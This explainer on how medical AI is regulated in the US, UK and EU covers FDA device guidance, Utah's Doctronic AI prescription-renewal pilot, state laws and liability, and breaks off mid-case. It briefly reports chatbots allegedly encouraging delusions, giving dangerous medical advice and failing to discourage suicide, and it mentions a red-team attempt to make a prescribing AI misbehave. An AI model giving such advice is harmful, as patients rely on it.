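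ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* confirms that the four conditions in the Act still apply. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* explains that a tool with a single recommendation is still technically a device, so FDA could start enforcing the rules again without asking Congress. The revision changes little for consumer chatbots. The agency's summary of the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), says that its existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

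### Five products

An AI scribe that only drafts notes for a clinician to check is probably not a device, because its purpose is documentation. Hall Render lists clinical documentation among the uses that may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Covington reads the January guidance as favourable to documentation tools, citing an example in which software drafts a summary from a radiologist's findings. But the law treats each function separately. If the scribe adds "consider heart failure" to Anna's note when nobody mentioned it, that function is a recommendation and has to meet the four conditions.

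**A coding tool** is the clearest example of software excluded from medical device regulation, because billing is administrative. It comes closer to decision support if it is used while the patient is still in hospital. For example, software might detect a low blood count and prompt the doctor to add "acute anaemia from blood loss". The prompt is meant to raise the bill, but it also suggests a diagnosis that could change the treatment.

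A recommendation tool for doctors may or may not count as a medical device, depending partly on the data it analyzes. A tool that reads a patient's record, lists three possible causes of her swelling and links each to a guideline can fall outside the definition. If it also interprets the raw signal from her heart tracing, it is a device, however clearly it shows the basis for its suggestions.

A wellness chatbot that gives tips on sleep, exercise or everyday stress falls outside device law or within the FDA's wellness policy. It becomes a device if its maker says it treats depression. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by November 2025, but none for mental health conditions. No chatbot therefore had FDA authorisation to treat depression at that time.

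**A chatbot whose maker says it diagnoses patients** is a device. The legal definition of a device includes diagnosis, the decision-support exclusion covers only advice to professionals, and the wellness policy doesn't extend to disease. A general chatbot that offers a likely cause for Anna's swelling, but whose maker doesn't claim it can diagnose, is much harder to classify. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although many people ask chatbots what is causing their symptoms.

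Very few generative products have been through the FDA's process. MedTech Dive wrote after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the agency cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025. Clearance allows a product to be sold but doesn't mean it is on the market, which may explain the difference. UpDoc has a narrow purpose and works under a clinician's supervision. Its language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical content.

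### How the FDA might rank the risk

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency did not address whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

The FDA's main idea is a grid. The horizontal axis shows how independently the software acts, in four steps: giving information, such as a heart-risk score, without directing anyone to act; directing someone to act; acting under a clinician's supervision; and acting fully autonomously. The vertical axis shows how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, reproduces several of the FDA's examples.

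| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The FDA would judge advice by its substance. An output can direct someone to act even if it avoids words such as "should", and Hall Render notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A conversation can also begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions, so the FDA is asking how to assess long exchanges. It would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital trips as harm, so a developer couldn't pass a safety test by sending everybody to the emergency department.

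By these standards, the chatbot that told Anna her swelling could wait would rank fairly high. It effectively directed her to stay at home, and the result could be severe if her heart was failing. But the grid applies only to devices, and *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA did not say which generative functions are devices. The agency could therefore have a sound method for ranking a chatbot's risk but never apply it. Covington adds that the FDA did not explain how the grid relates to the three device classes, or how much evidence each part of it would require.

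*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to ISO 14971, an established device-safety standard that combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this view, harm becomes more likely as software becomes more independent, because people oversee it less. That holds only if the oversight works. If a supervisor approves nearly everything a tool produces, the tool could be about as dangerous as an autonomous one, yet it would rank lower.

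### An exam modelled on medical training

Regulators traditionally test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. The FDA wrote that for generative AI this range "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Anna alone, for example, could describe her ankles in thousands of ways. The FDA is therefore considering an approach based on how medicine assesses trainees, who also can't be tested on every possible case.

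The maker would first run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, on the finished product as patients or doctors would use it. Innolitics lists ten things these could test, including whether the software recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, stays within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, asks the right follow-up questions, and gives the same answer when someone rephrases a complaint. The maker would have to set the pass mark in advance.

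The second stage would check performance in real or realistic conditions. Possible methods, in rough order of rigour, are:

- running the software on past patients' data
- running it alongside normal care with its outputs hidden from clinicians
- having trained actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its outputs on real cases
- a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients from the start

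The FDA would match the testing method to the risk, so not every product would need a prospective study. Actors may be a poor choice for testing a consumer chatbot. Real users in the Oxford study left out symptoms and then ignored good suggestions, and a trained actor who knows the script is less likely to do either.

Lenz considers the methods reasonable but thinks the FDA has left out a step. A manufacturer normally derives the pass mark from a specification of what the device has to do, and the FDA doesn't discuss how to write that specification for software whose outputs vary.

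### Files on foundation models

Most of these products rely on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that usually belongs to another company. A device maker may know little about how that company trained or tested the model. The FDA is asking whether foundation-model developers should be able to send the agency a confidential file, which device makers could cite in their own applications with the developer's permission. FDA reviewers could read the file even if the device maker could not.

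According to Hall Render, the file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments about updates. Ten companies that use the same model would then not each have to try to document it. The file would not count as approval of the model for medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

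The plan's main weakness is that the files would be voluntary. The FDA refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose" in a question that Innolitics quotes. A developer that earns little from medical devices has few reasons to tell a health regulator about its model's failures. Device makers may have more success requiring notice of updates in their contracts, if they are large enough customers to insist.

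### Less proof before release, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should accept greater uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards is stronger. A maker might rerun the original benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for a gradual decline in performance. Software agents could do some of this work, but they would need testing too.

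Innolitics strongly supports trading studies before release for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of people, can bankrupt a small company, and misses failures that appear only in use. The firm sells the kind of monitoring it recommends, but its argument that a study covers only one version is sound. The drawback is that failures reach patients before anyone finds them. Monitoring can limit how many people a fault harms, provided that someone detects it and the maker can quickly withdraw or repair the product.

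Lenz doubts that the agency will do this. The FDA has said that data collected after release could fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She adds that the FDA might need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring.

A decision may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance documents came only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through its decisions on individual products, and it may do so again.

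### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies were among the commenters.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. A hospital can audit its own results, but it can't examine how a developer built its model or retrain the model when it fails. The AMA has also called for risk-based oversight.

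In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation-model companies, supports using the grid's two axes to decide how much evidence a product needs, but opposes letting the grid become a new system of device classes. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples.

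The Chamber also objects to the idea of "competency", because a good score might suggest a general, human-like ability. It would rather test each task a product is meant to perform. ChatGPT Health's record supports this objection, since the product recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions every time but usually understated the urgency of an asthma attack. A medical student who handled the first two perfectly would probably have learnt about the third, but the same can't be assumed of a language model.

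Patients have the most at stake in a different dispute, over whether software they use themselves should be rated riskier by default. The FDA is considering this because patients may be unable to check the output. The Chamber argues that the rating should depend on what happens between the output and the treatment, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. That is reasonable for an app that prepares questions for Anna's next appointment, but not for one that advises her to skip the appointment, because the reviewer would then never see the advice.

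The Chamber and the providers disagree over the same argument. If having a human reviewer lowers a product's risk rating, its maker can provide less evidence and doctors have to do more of the checking. Developers would then benefit from naming a reviewer even if that person had no time to review anything.

After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

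### Britain and the European Union

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), treats scribes much as American law does. It exempts tools that only summarise a consultation, relying on the clinician to review the summary, even though Healthwatch heard of errors that a professional had missed. NHS England had been stricter in its April 2025 guidance, where it said that a scribe that used generative AI to summarise would probably count as a device.

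Classifying scribes as medical devices might not have achieved much by itself. Britain's device rules date from 2002 and put much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class. The maker of such a product declares that it meets the requirements and registers it with the MHRA, so no outside body has to test whether its notes are accurate.

The EU is stricter about software that advises doctors. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 26, 2021, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the product or the maker's quality system. The EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for tools whose reasoning a doctor can review.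 The tool that lists three causes of Anna's swelling could therefore be sold in Ohio without review, but would need a notified body's certificate in Germany.

Billing software has no medical purpose, so it also falls outside the European rules. The status of a scribe is less clear. It does more than store or send information, but the regulation covers it only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so coverage again depends largely on how the maker describes it.

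The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules, which take effect in stages. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to tell companies that build on their models what those models can and can't do, with exceptions for some open-source models. The FDA is only asking whether developers might volunteer similar information. Since August 2, 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

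The AI Act's most important requirements for medical AI don't apply yet. The Act classes an AI product as high-risk if it needs a notified body under the device rules, and the product's maker will have to meet standards for data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to apply on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2, 2028. For now, most European scrutiny happens under the Medical Device Regulation.

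### What a review before release can detect

A review before release works best for faults that are common and that somebody thought to test for. If ChatGPT Health's maker had sought clearance, testing might well have revealed that its crisis banner disappeared when a suicidal man added normal blood results. Reviewers could also demand results by sex, race or accent, and refuse a product whose maker tested only the underlying model, not the whole product. A company that expects a review may also look for faults that it might otherwise leave for its users to find.

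A high benchmark score can overstate how well a product will work for patients. The FDA acknowledges that public test cases may have been in a model's training data, which would inflate its score. The test cases may also be too easy for current models, or unlike the patients who will use the product. Secret test cases solve the first problem but need constant replacement.

Small changes are hard to detect, even with a good test. Suppose a chatbot's advice is not urgent enough in 5% of emergencies, and an update raises this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance, the maker would need to test each version on a separate set of about 430 emergencies. If the rate rose only to 6%, the maker would need about 8,100 for each version. Running the same cases through both versions would reduce these numbers, but the maker would still need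 many more emergencies than the published tests of chatbots have used. If the product handled a million emergencies a year, a rise from 5% to 6% would mean 10,000 more people getting advice that was not urgent enough.

A product can change when its maker edits its instructions or the sources it searches, but also when another company updates the foundation model, in which case the maker might not know there is anything to test. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options the FDA is considering for changes, which range from the maker documenting them in its own quality system to the agency authorising them first. A maker can also ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes and how the maker will test them. Such a plan suits a planned update to a dosing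 table much better than a new foundation model, whose differences nobody can list in advance.

A device maker could reduce the problem by paying for a fixed version of the model and testing each replacement before switching, for as long as the developer keeps the old version available. Innolitics has also proposed rerunning a set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes. Device law doesn't require either precaution for products that aren't devices. The vendor of Anna's scribe could replace the model without telling the FDA, and her doctor would continue signing notes as usual.

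## Who checks AI that advises or treats patients with no clinician in between?

When a chatbot advises a patient directly, the company that makes it does most of the checking. Outsiders can repeat some of the company's tests, but they can't see the chatbot's conversations or find out what happened to the patients. State laws in California and Illinois mostly control what a chatbot may call itself and who may offer therapy, not whether its advice is right. State attorneys general have sued OpenAI, but only after people reported harm. Utah has gone further than other states by letting an AI renew prescriptions. About seven months after the launch, doctors at the company behind that AI were still reviewing every renewal, but the plan is for them to review only a sample.

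### What a company can check about itself

OpenAI tests its models with HealthBench, which it published in May 2025. According to *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 262 doctors who between them had practised in 60 countries wrote marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion can add as many as 10 points for something a good answer should contain, or subtract as many as 10 for something harmful. A language model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers. An answer's score is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned.

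Suppose the criteria for Anna's question about her swollen ankles give 10 points for asking whether she is breathless, 6 for explaining that her tablet can cause swelling, 5 for telling her not to stop it without advice, and 4 for plain language. A reply that does everything except ask about breathlessness gets 15 of the 25 points, or 60%. A reply that only asks about breathlessness and tells her not to stop the tablet without advice also gets 60%. The first reply could miss heart failure, while the second is only unhelpful. OpenAI's best model at the time, o3, scored 60% on the whole test, but that score alone doesn't show which kind of mistake the model made.

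Using GPT-4.1 as the marker is less of a concern because it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. It also checks for specific items on a list, the approach that worked best in Fox's tests.

OpenAI released the conversations, criteria and marking software, so other researchers can repeat the test. But later models may have been trained on the published cases, and the app that patients use may behave differently from the underlying model. The test also doesn't measure how people decide what to do after reading the chatbot's answer, which is where many users in the Oxford study went wrong.

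OpenAI says its panel of doctors had given feedback on model answers more than 600,000 times by the launch of ChatGPT Health in January 2026. No university team could afford that much review. But OpenAI chooses the doctors and decides which results to publish and whether a bad result should delay a release.

OpenAI's usage policies are a weaker safeguard. Since October 2025 they have barred people from using its services for tailored medical advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed, so Anna could still ask about her ankles and get an answer with no professional involved. The policy does give OpenAI grounds to act against a company that builds an unsupervised "AI doctor" on its models.

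Crisis routing means detecting that a user may be in danger and directing them to a helpline or other human help. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Newer models have since replaced both versions.

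Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the 1.2 million figure, because only the company has the conversations. Outsiders can still test the product as users, as Ramaswamy's team did with the crisis banner. They don't need OpenAI's permission, but their tests cover only the cases they think to try.

### California and Illinois

California's AB 3030, in effect since January 1, 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's practice uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The message must include a notice that AI produced it and instructions for reaching a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay on screen throughout. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt. State health officials enforce the law against hospitals and clinics, and the medical boards enforce it against doctors.

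AB 3030 doesn't require the notice if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message, but it sets no standard for that review. Since doctors missed most of the planted errors in Biro's simulation, a patient could get a wrong answer that a doctor had only skimmed and never learn that software wrote it. The law also doesn't cover technology companies that aren't health care providers. Anna's clinic would owe her a notice if it ran the chatbot she asked about her ankles, but the law wouldn't apply if she used ChatGPT at home.

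AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, does apply to technology companies. It bars the developer or operator of an AI system from using words, in advertising or in the product, that suggest a licensed human is providing the care or advice. A company whose chatbot introduced itself as "Dr. Lee, your cardiologist" would break the law, and each use of such a term counts as a separate violation. The boards that license health professionals enforce the law and can ask a court to stop violations. But a chatbot that identifies itself as an AI can tell a heart-failure patient to wait two weeks without violating AB 489.

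Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. They may use AI for paperwork and other support, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist, make therapeutic decisions, or produce treatment plans without a professional's review. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

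The Illinois law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. It probably doesn't cover a general chatbot whose maker never offers therapy, even though people use such chatbots to talk about depression. The law may therefore remove products openly marketed as therapists without affecting the most widely used chatbots.

California's SB 243 comes closer to checking behaviour. Since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots, which are built to meet people's social needs, have had to maintain and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation of the law can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but that count can't show how many users needed a referral and didn't get one.

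### Lawsuits after harm

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14. As Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. On health, they allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

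The states still have to prove these allegations. But a lawsuit can uncover evidence that no other outside check can, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal test results and the conversations in question. Those records would show what the company knew about its product when it advertised it.

Lawsuits are also slow. OpenAI may replace its models several times before a court rules on the version that someone used in 2025, and a settlement could keep the evidence secret. The most serious cases are the most likely to reach an attorney general. If a chatbot's advice only delays a diagnosis by a month, the patient may never suspect that the advice was to blame.

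### How Doctronic's AI renews a prescription

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product (a regulatory sandbox). In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. Doctronic's AI prescription renewal service went live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The state announced it on January 6 in Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describing it as the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI legally take part in renewal decisions.

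The signed contract is public under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). It lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions for 192 listed medicines, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins. Each renewal may last 30, 60 or 90 days, and the AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. The program excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injectables. Warfarin and lithium, which need regular blood tests, aren't on the list. But some listed drugs carry serious risks, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms.

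The list also includes amlodipine, a blood-pressure tablet that can make ankles swell. Suppose Anna takes amlodipine, lives in Utah, and asks Doctronic to renew it before telling any doctor about her ankles. She proves her identity and photographs the bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the label, then looks for a newer prescription through Surescripts, a national prescription network. Both sources show 5 mg, so the 10 mg in her doctor's note doesn't affect the renewal.

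The software then asks Anna what the tablet is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests she should have had. If she mentions her ankles, it should pass the case to a doctor, but if she blames the hot weather and doesn't mention them, it may renew the tablet.

A case also goes to a doctor if the software finds conflicting information or a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the request falls outside clinical guidelines. Patients can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists can also send a renewal back, and Doctronic has to tell them that an AI issued it. So a licensed professional is still involved before the patient gets the tablets, though the contract doesn't require Doctronic to show the pharmacist Anna's answers.

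### From every case to a sample

The contract reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

A human therefore reviews renewals before they take effect in phase one, but from phase two any review comes afterwards. A doctor who finds a mistake a day later can still phone the patient, and with a 90-day supply of tablets that would often be soon enough. In phase three, doctors do not review most patients' renewals.

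Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will have doctors check 10% of cases in phase two, before it moves to long-term sampling, but the contract requires them to check every case in that phase. The director of the state office can amend the plan in writing.

The contract lists measures for deciding whether Doctronic can move forward, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required level for any of them. The state says only that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety, so officials will decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

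The number of patients is also small for detecting rare harm. If none of the first 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as about 0.24%.

Sampling would do little to fill that gap. Suppose the service later handles 10,000 renewals a month, five of which are dangerous. A random 5% sample has a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 41% chance. Doctronic could do better by reviewing every renewal of a blood thinner and very few of vitamins. The contract calls for "structured" sampling but doesn't specify whether riskier drugs get more of it. It also requires a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI passed to doctors, though the most dangerous mistakes are likely to be cases the AI should have passed on but didn't.

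Doctronic must send the state a monthly report of how many requests its AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, any complaints, and a random sample of cases with patients' names removed. It must also report any harm it learns of, but the contract doesn't require it to follow up with patients or search hospital records, and a patient who collapses at home and goes to hospital may never tell the company. The state can end the agreement at any time.

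### Results so far

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious.

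A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The first doctor approved about 66 of those, and neither doctor would approve about two of them on the information available.

The 97% figure is generous, because only the disputed renewals got a second opinion and one approval was enough. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation to the medical board states that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a second doctor would probably have questioned about six of the 66 renewals that the first approved.

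The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information its AI had collected. They could notice a missing laboratory result but were less likely to notice a symptom the patient hadn't mentioned. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which could correct for the reviewers' ties to the company. The evaluators would have to talk to patients or see their medical records to find unreported symptoms.

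Other safety findings are reassuring but limited. After about three months, the state office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Where doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office thinks they are unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about advantages such as round-the-clock service and support in several languages.

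The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch. The state has removed one drug from the list, asked for better links with patients' records and regular doctors, and had the terms and conditions changed to clarify liability. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. Fewer patients would then wait unnecessarily, but the doctors' 91% agreement rate might no longer apply, because they tested the system before the change. The state says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

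The contract runs for 12 months from signing and allows one extension of up to a year. Under those terms, the pilot needed an extension to continue past October 24, 2026.

### The argument over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned about the program only after it had started, called for its immediate suspension in an April 20 letter signed by 11 of the board's 14 members. The signers argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Without that assessment, patients can spend years on a drug that no longer suits them.

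The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That approval answers an objection to phase one, but the board was also worried about what would follow it. The American College of Physicians likewise objected to any plan for AI to approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time of renewal. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the suspension and asked for oversight that is "substantive, not symbolic". The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

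Supporters point out that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is true of Anna's practice, staff might approve her amlodipine in seconds without asking about side effects, and Doctronic's questions would be an improvement. Matt Pavelle, the company's other founder, attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to obstacles such as running out of refills or being unable to afford the drug. An AI that renews prescriptions removes only some of those obstacles.

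The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison when it considers whether Doctronic should need access to each patient's medical record. It weighs the advantages of access against the information American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. This is a fair standard for a new service, though it could also excuse the bad habit of renewing prescriptions without asking questions. A regular doctor who does this with Anna's tablet may at least remember her. If Doctronic renews it instead, the contract doesn't require the company to tell that doctor.

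The evidence from before the launch doesn't settle whether AI prescription renewals are safe. Doctronic's proposal cites a study, co-written by the company's founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. But most urgent-care patients have a new problem, while the risk in a renewal comes from slow changes in someone who feels much the same as before. Neither side has a trial comparing hospital admissions and missed doses after AI renewals and ordinary ones, which would be far more useful than any agreement rate.

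The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, who wrote that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". She also criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation, which the state has since begun to address. She warned of scope creep, in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the same scrutiny as before. The state now lists her among its advisers on AI in health care.

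### AI prescribing beyond the first pilot

Utah was asking its medical board for help with about 40 new proposals for health care pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce has also made a 12-month agreement with Legion Health, a mental health company. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that August AI will handle refills for chronic diseases and Nolla Health will handle first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription would be a larger step than a refill, because no doctor would have already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug.

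Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026). Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ABC News that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. One approach Utah is considering is similar. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division could then discipline it much as it does doctors.

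At least two bills in Congress would affect this kind of AI. The GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025, would require a chatbot to tell users regularly that it is not human and doesn't provide medical or psychological services. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in January 2025, would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it.

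Doctronic has the state's permission, and its executives regard its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had also asked the FDA. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026).

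## Who is liable when an AI error harms a patient?

In the United States, an injured patient will usually find it easiest to sue the clinician who signed the note or followed the advice, and the clinician's employer. The patient can also sue the hospital for its own failings and the company that made the software, but may struggle to get the evidence for those claims. Vendors' contracts often make the hospital or practice pay for the software's mistakes. Courts have decided few cases like these involving generative AI. In the EU, new rules will make it easier to sue developers over products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

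### Five routes to compensation

Malpractice is negligence by a health professional. The patient has to prove that the professional owed her a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and injured her as a result. A doctor owes a duty to a patient under treatment, so most disputes are about the other points. The standard of care is what a reasonably careful professional in the same field would have done in the same situation. Other professionals usually testify about what that is. To prove causation, the patient normally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury.

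The standard of care changes as practice changes. An opinion piece, KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), argues that a prudent psychiatrist's work increasingly includes overseeing the AI she uses. Using AI might itself one day become part of prudent practice. An older policy brief, the AMA's *AI state advocacy policy priorities*, lists doctors' liability both for using AI and for not using it as concerns.

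An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. If a patient proves that a doctor committed malpractice, the practice or hospital that employs the doctor has to pay. Many American hospital doctors are contractors, so the hospital may not be liable on this basis unless it led the patient to believe that the doctor worked for it.

A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by buying an AI scribe without testing it, ignoring its own audits or giving doctors no time to review drafts. The patient has to show what a careful hospital would have done, which is difficult while few standards exist. A patient in England could, though, cite NHS England's guidance that organisations should regularly audit AI-written notes.

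Product liability applies to companies that make or sell defective products. Under its strictest form, a patient has to prove that a defect in the product injured her, but not that the company was careless. The defect may be a missing warning or an unsafe design. If it is an unsafe design, many states also require her to describe a safer one that the company could have used. American courts have often treated software as a service or as information rather than a product, so a developer may first argue that product liability doesn't apply.

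The fifth route is a contract claim, a claim that someone broke a contractual promise. Patients rarely have a contract with the maker of a hospital's software. Contracts matter more between the hospital and the vendor, because they can determine who finally pays.

### How vendors' terms move the cost

A vendor's contract may disclaim responsibility for the software's output, cap what the vendor can owe, or require the customer to indemnify the vendor (cover its losses if someone sues). Physicians Practice (2026) reports that broad disclaimers are standard and that many practices sign without knowing what happens if an AI recommendation contributes to an error. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that vendors may resist giving broad indemnities themselves, especially when they use a customer's data to improve models for others.

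These terms can matter more than a court's finding of who was at fault. Suppose Anna, the invented patient, wins $1 million from her hospital, and the court finds the vendor 60% responsible. In many states, the hospital could claim $600,000 from the vendor. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, say $50,000, the hospital recovers only that and pays the other $950,000. The cap leaves the vendor with little financial reason to fix the fault, which the hospital can't fix itself.

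Anna never agreed to the cap, so it shouldn't limit her own claim against the vendor. The contract can still affect that claim if a court uses it to decide which tasks the vendor took on.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

A court did this in a case about Joshua Sampson, who was 29 when he visited a heart clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died eight months earlier of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Two family doctors owned the clinic and licensed a screening program from a Texas company, HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the readings to HeartWise, whose employees typed them into software that used fixed rules to mark each result normal or abnormal. The software was not generative AI, but the work was divided similarly, with a company producing a report and a clinic using it to treat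 patients.

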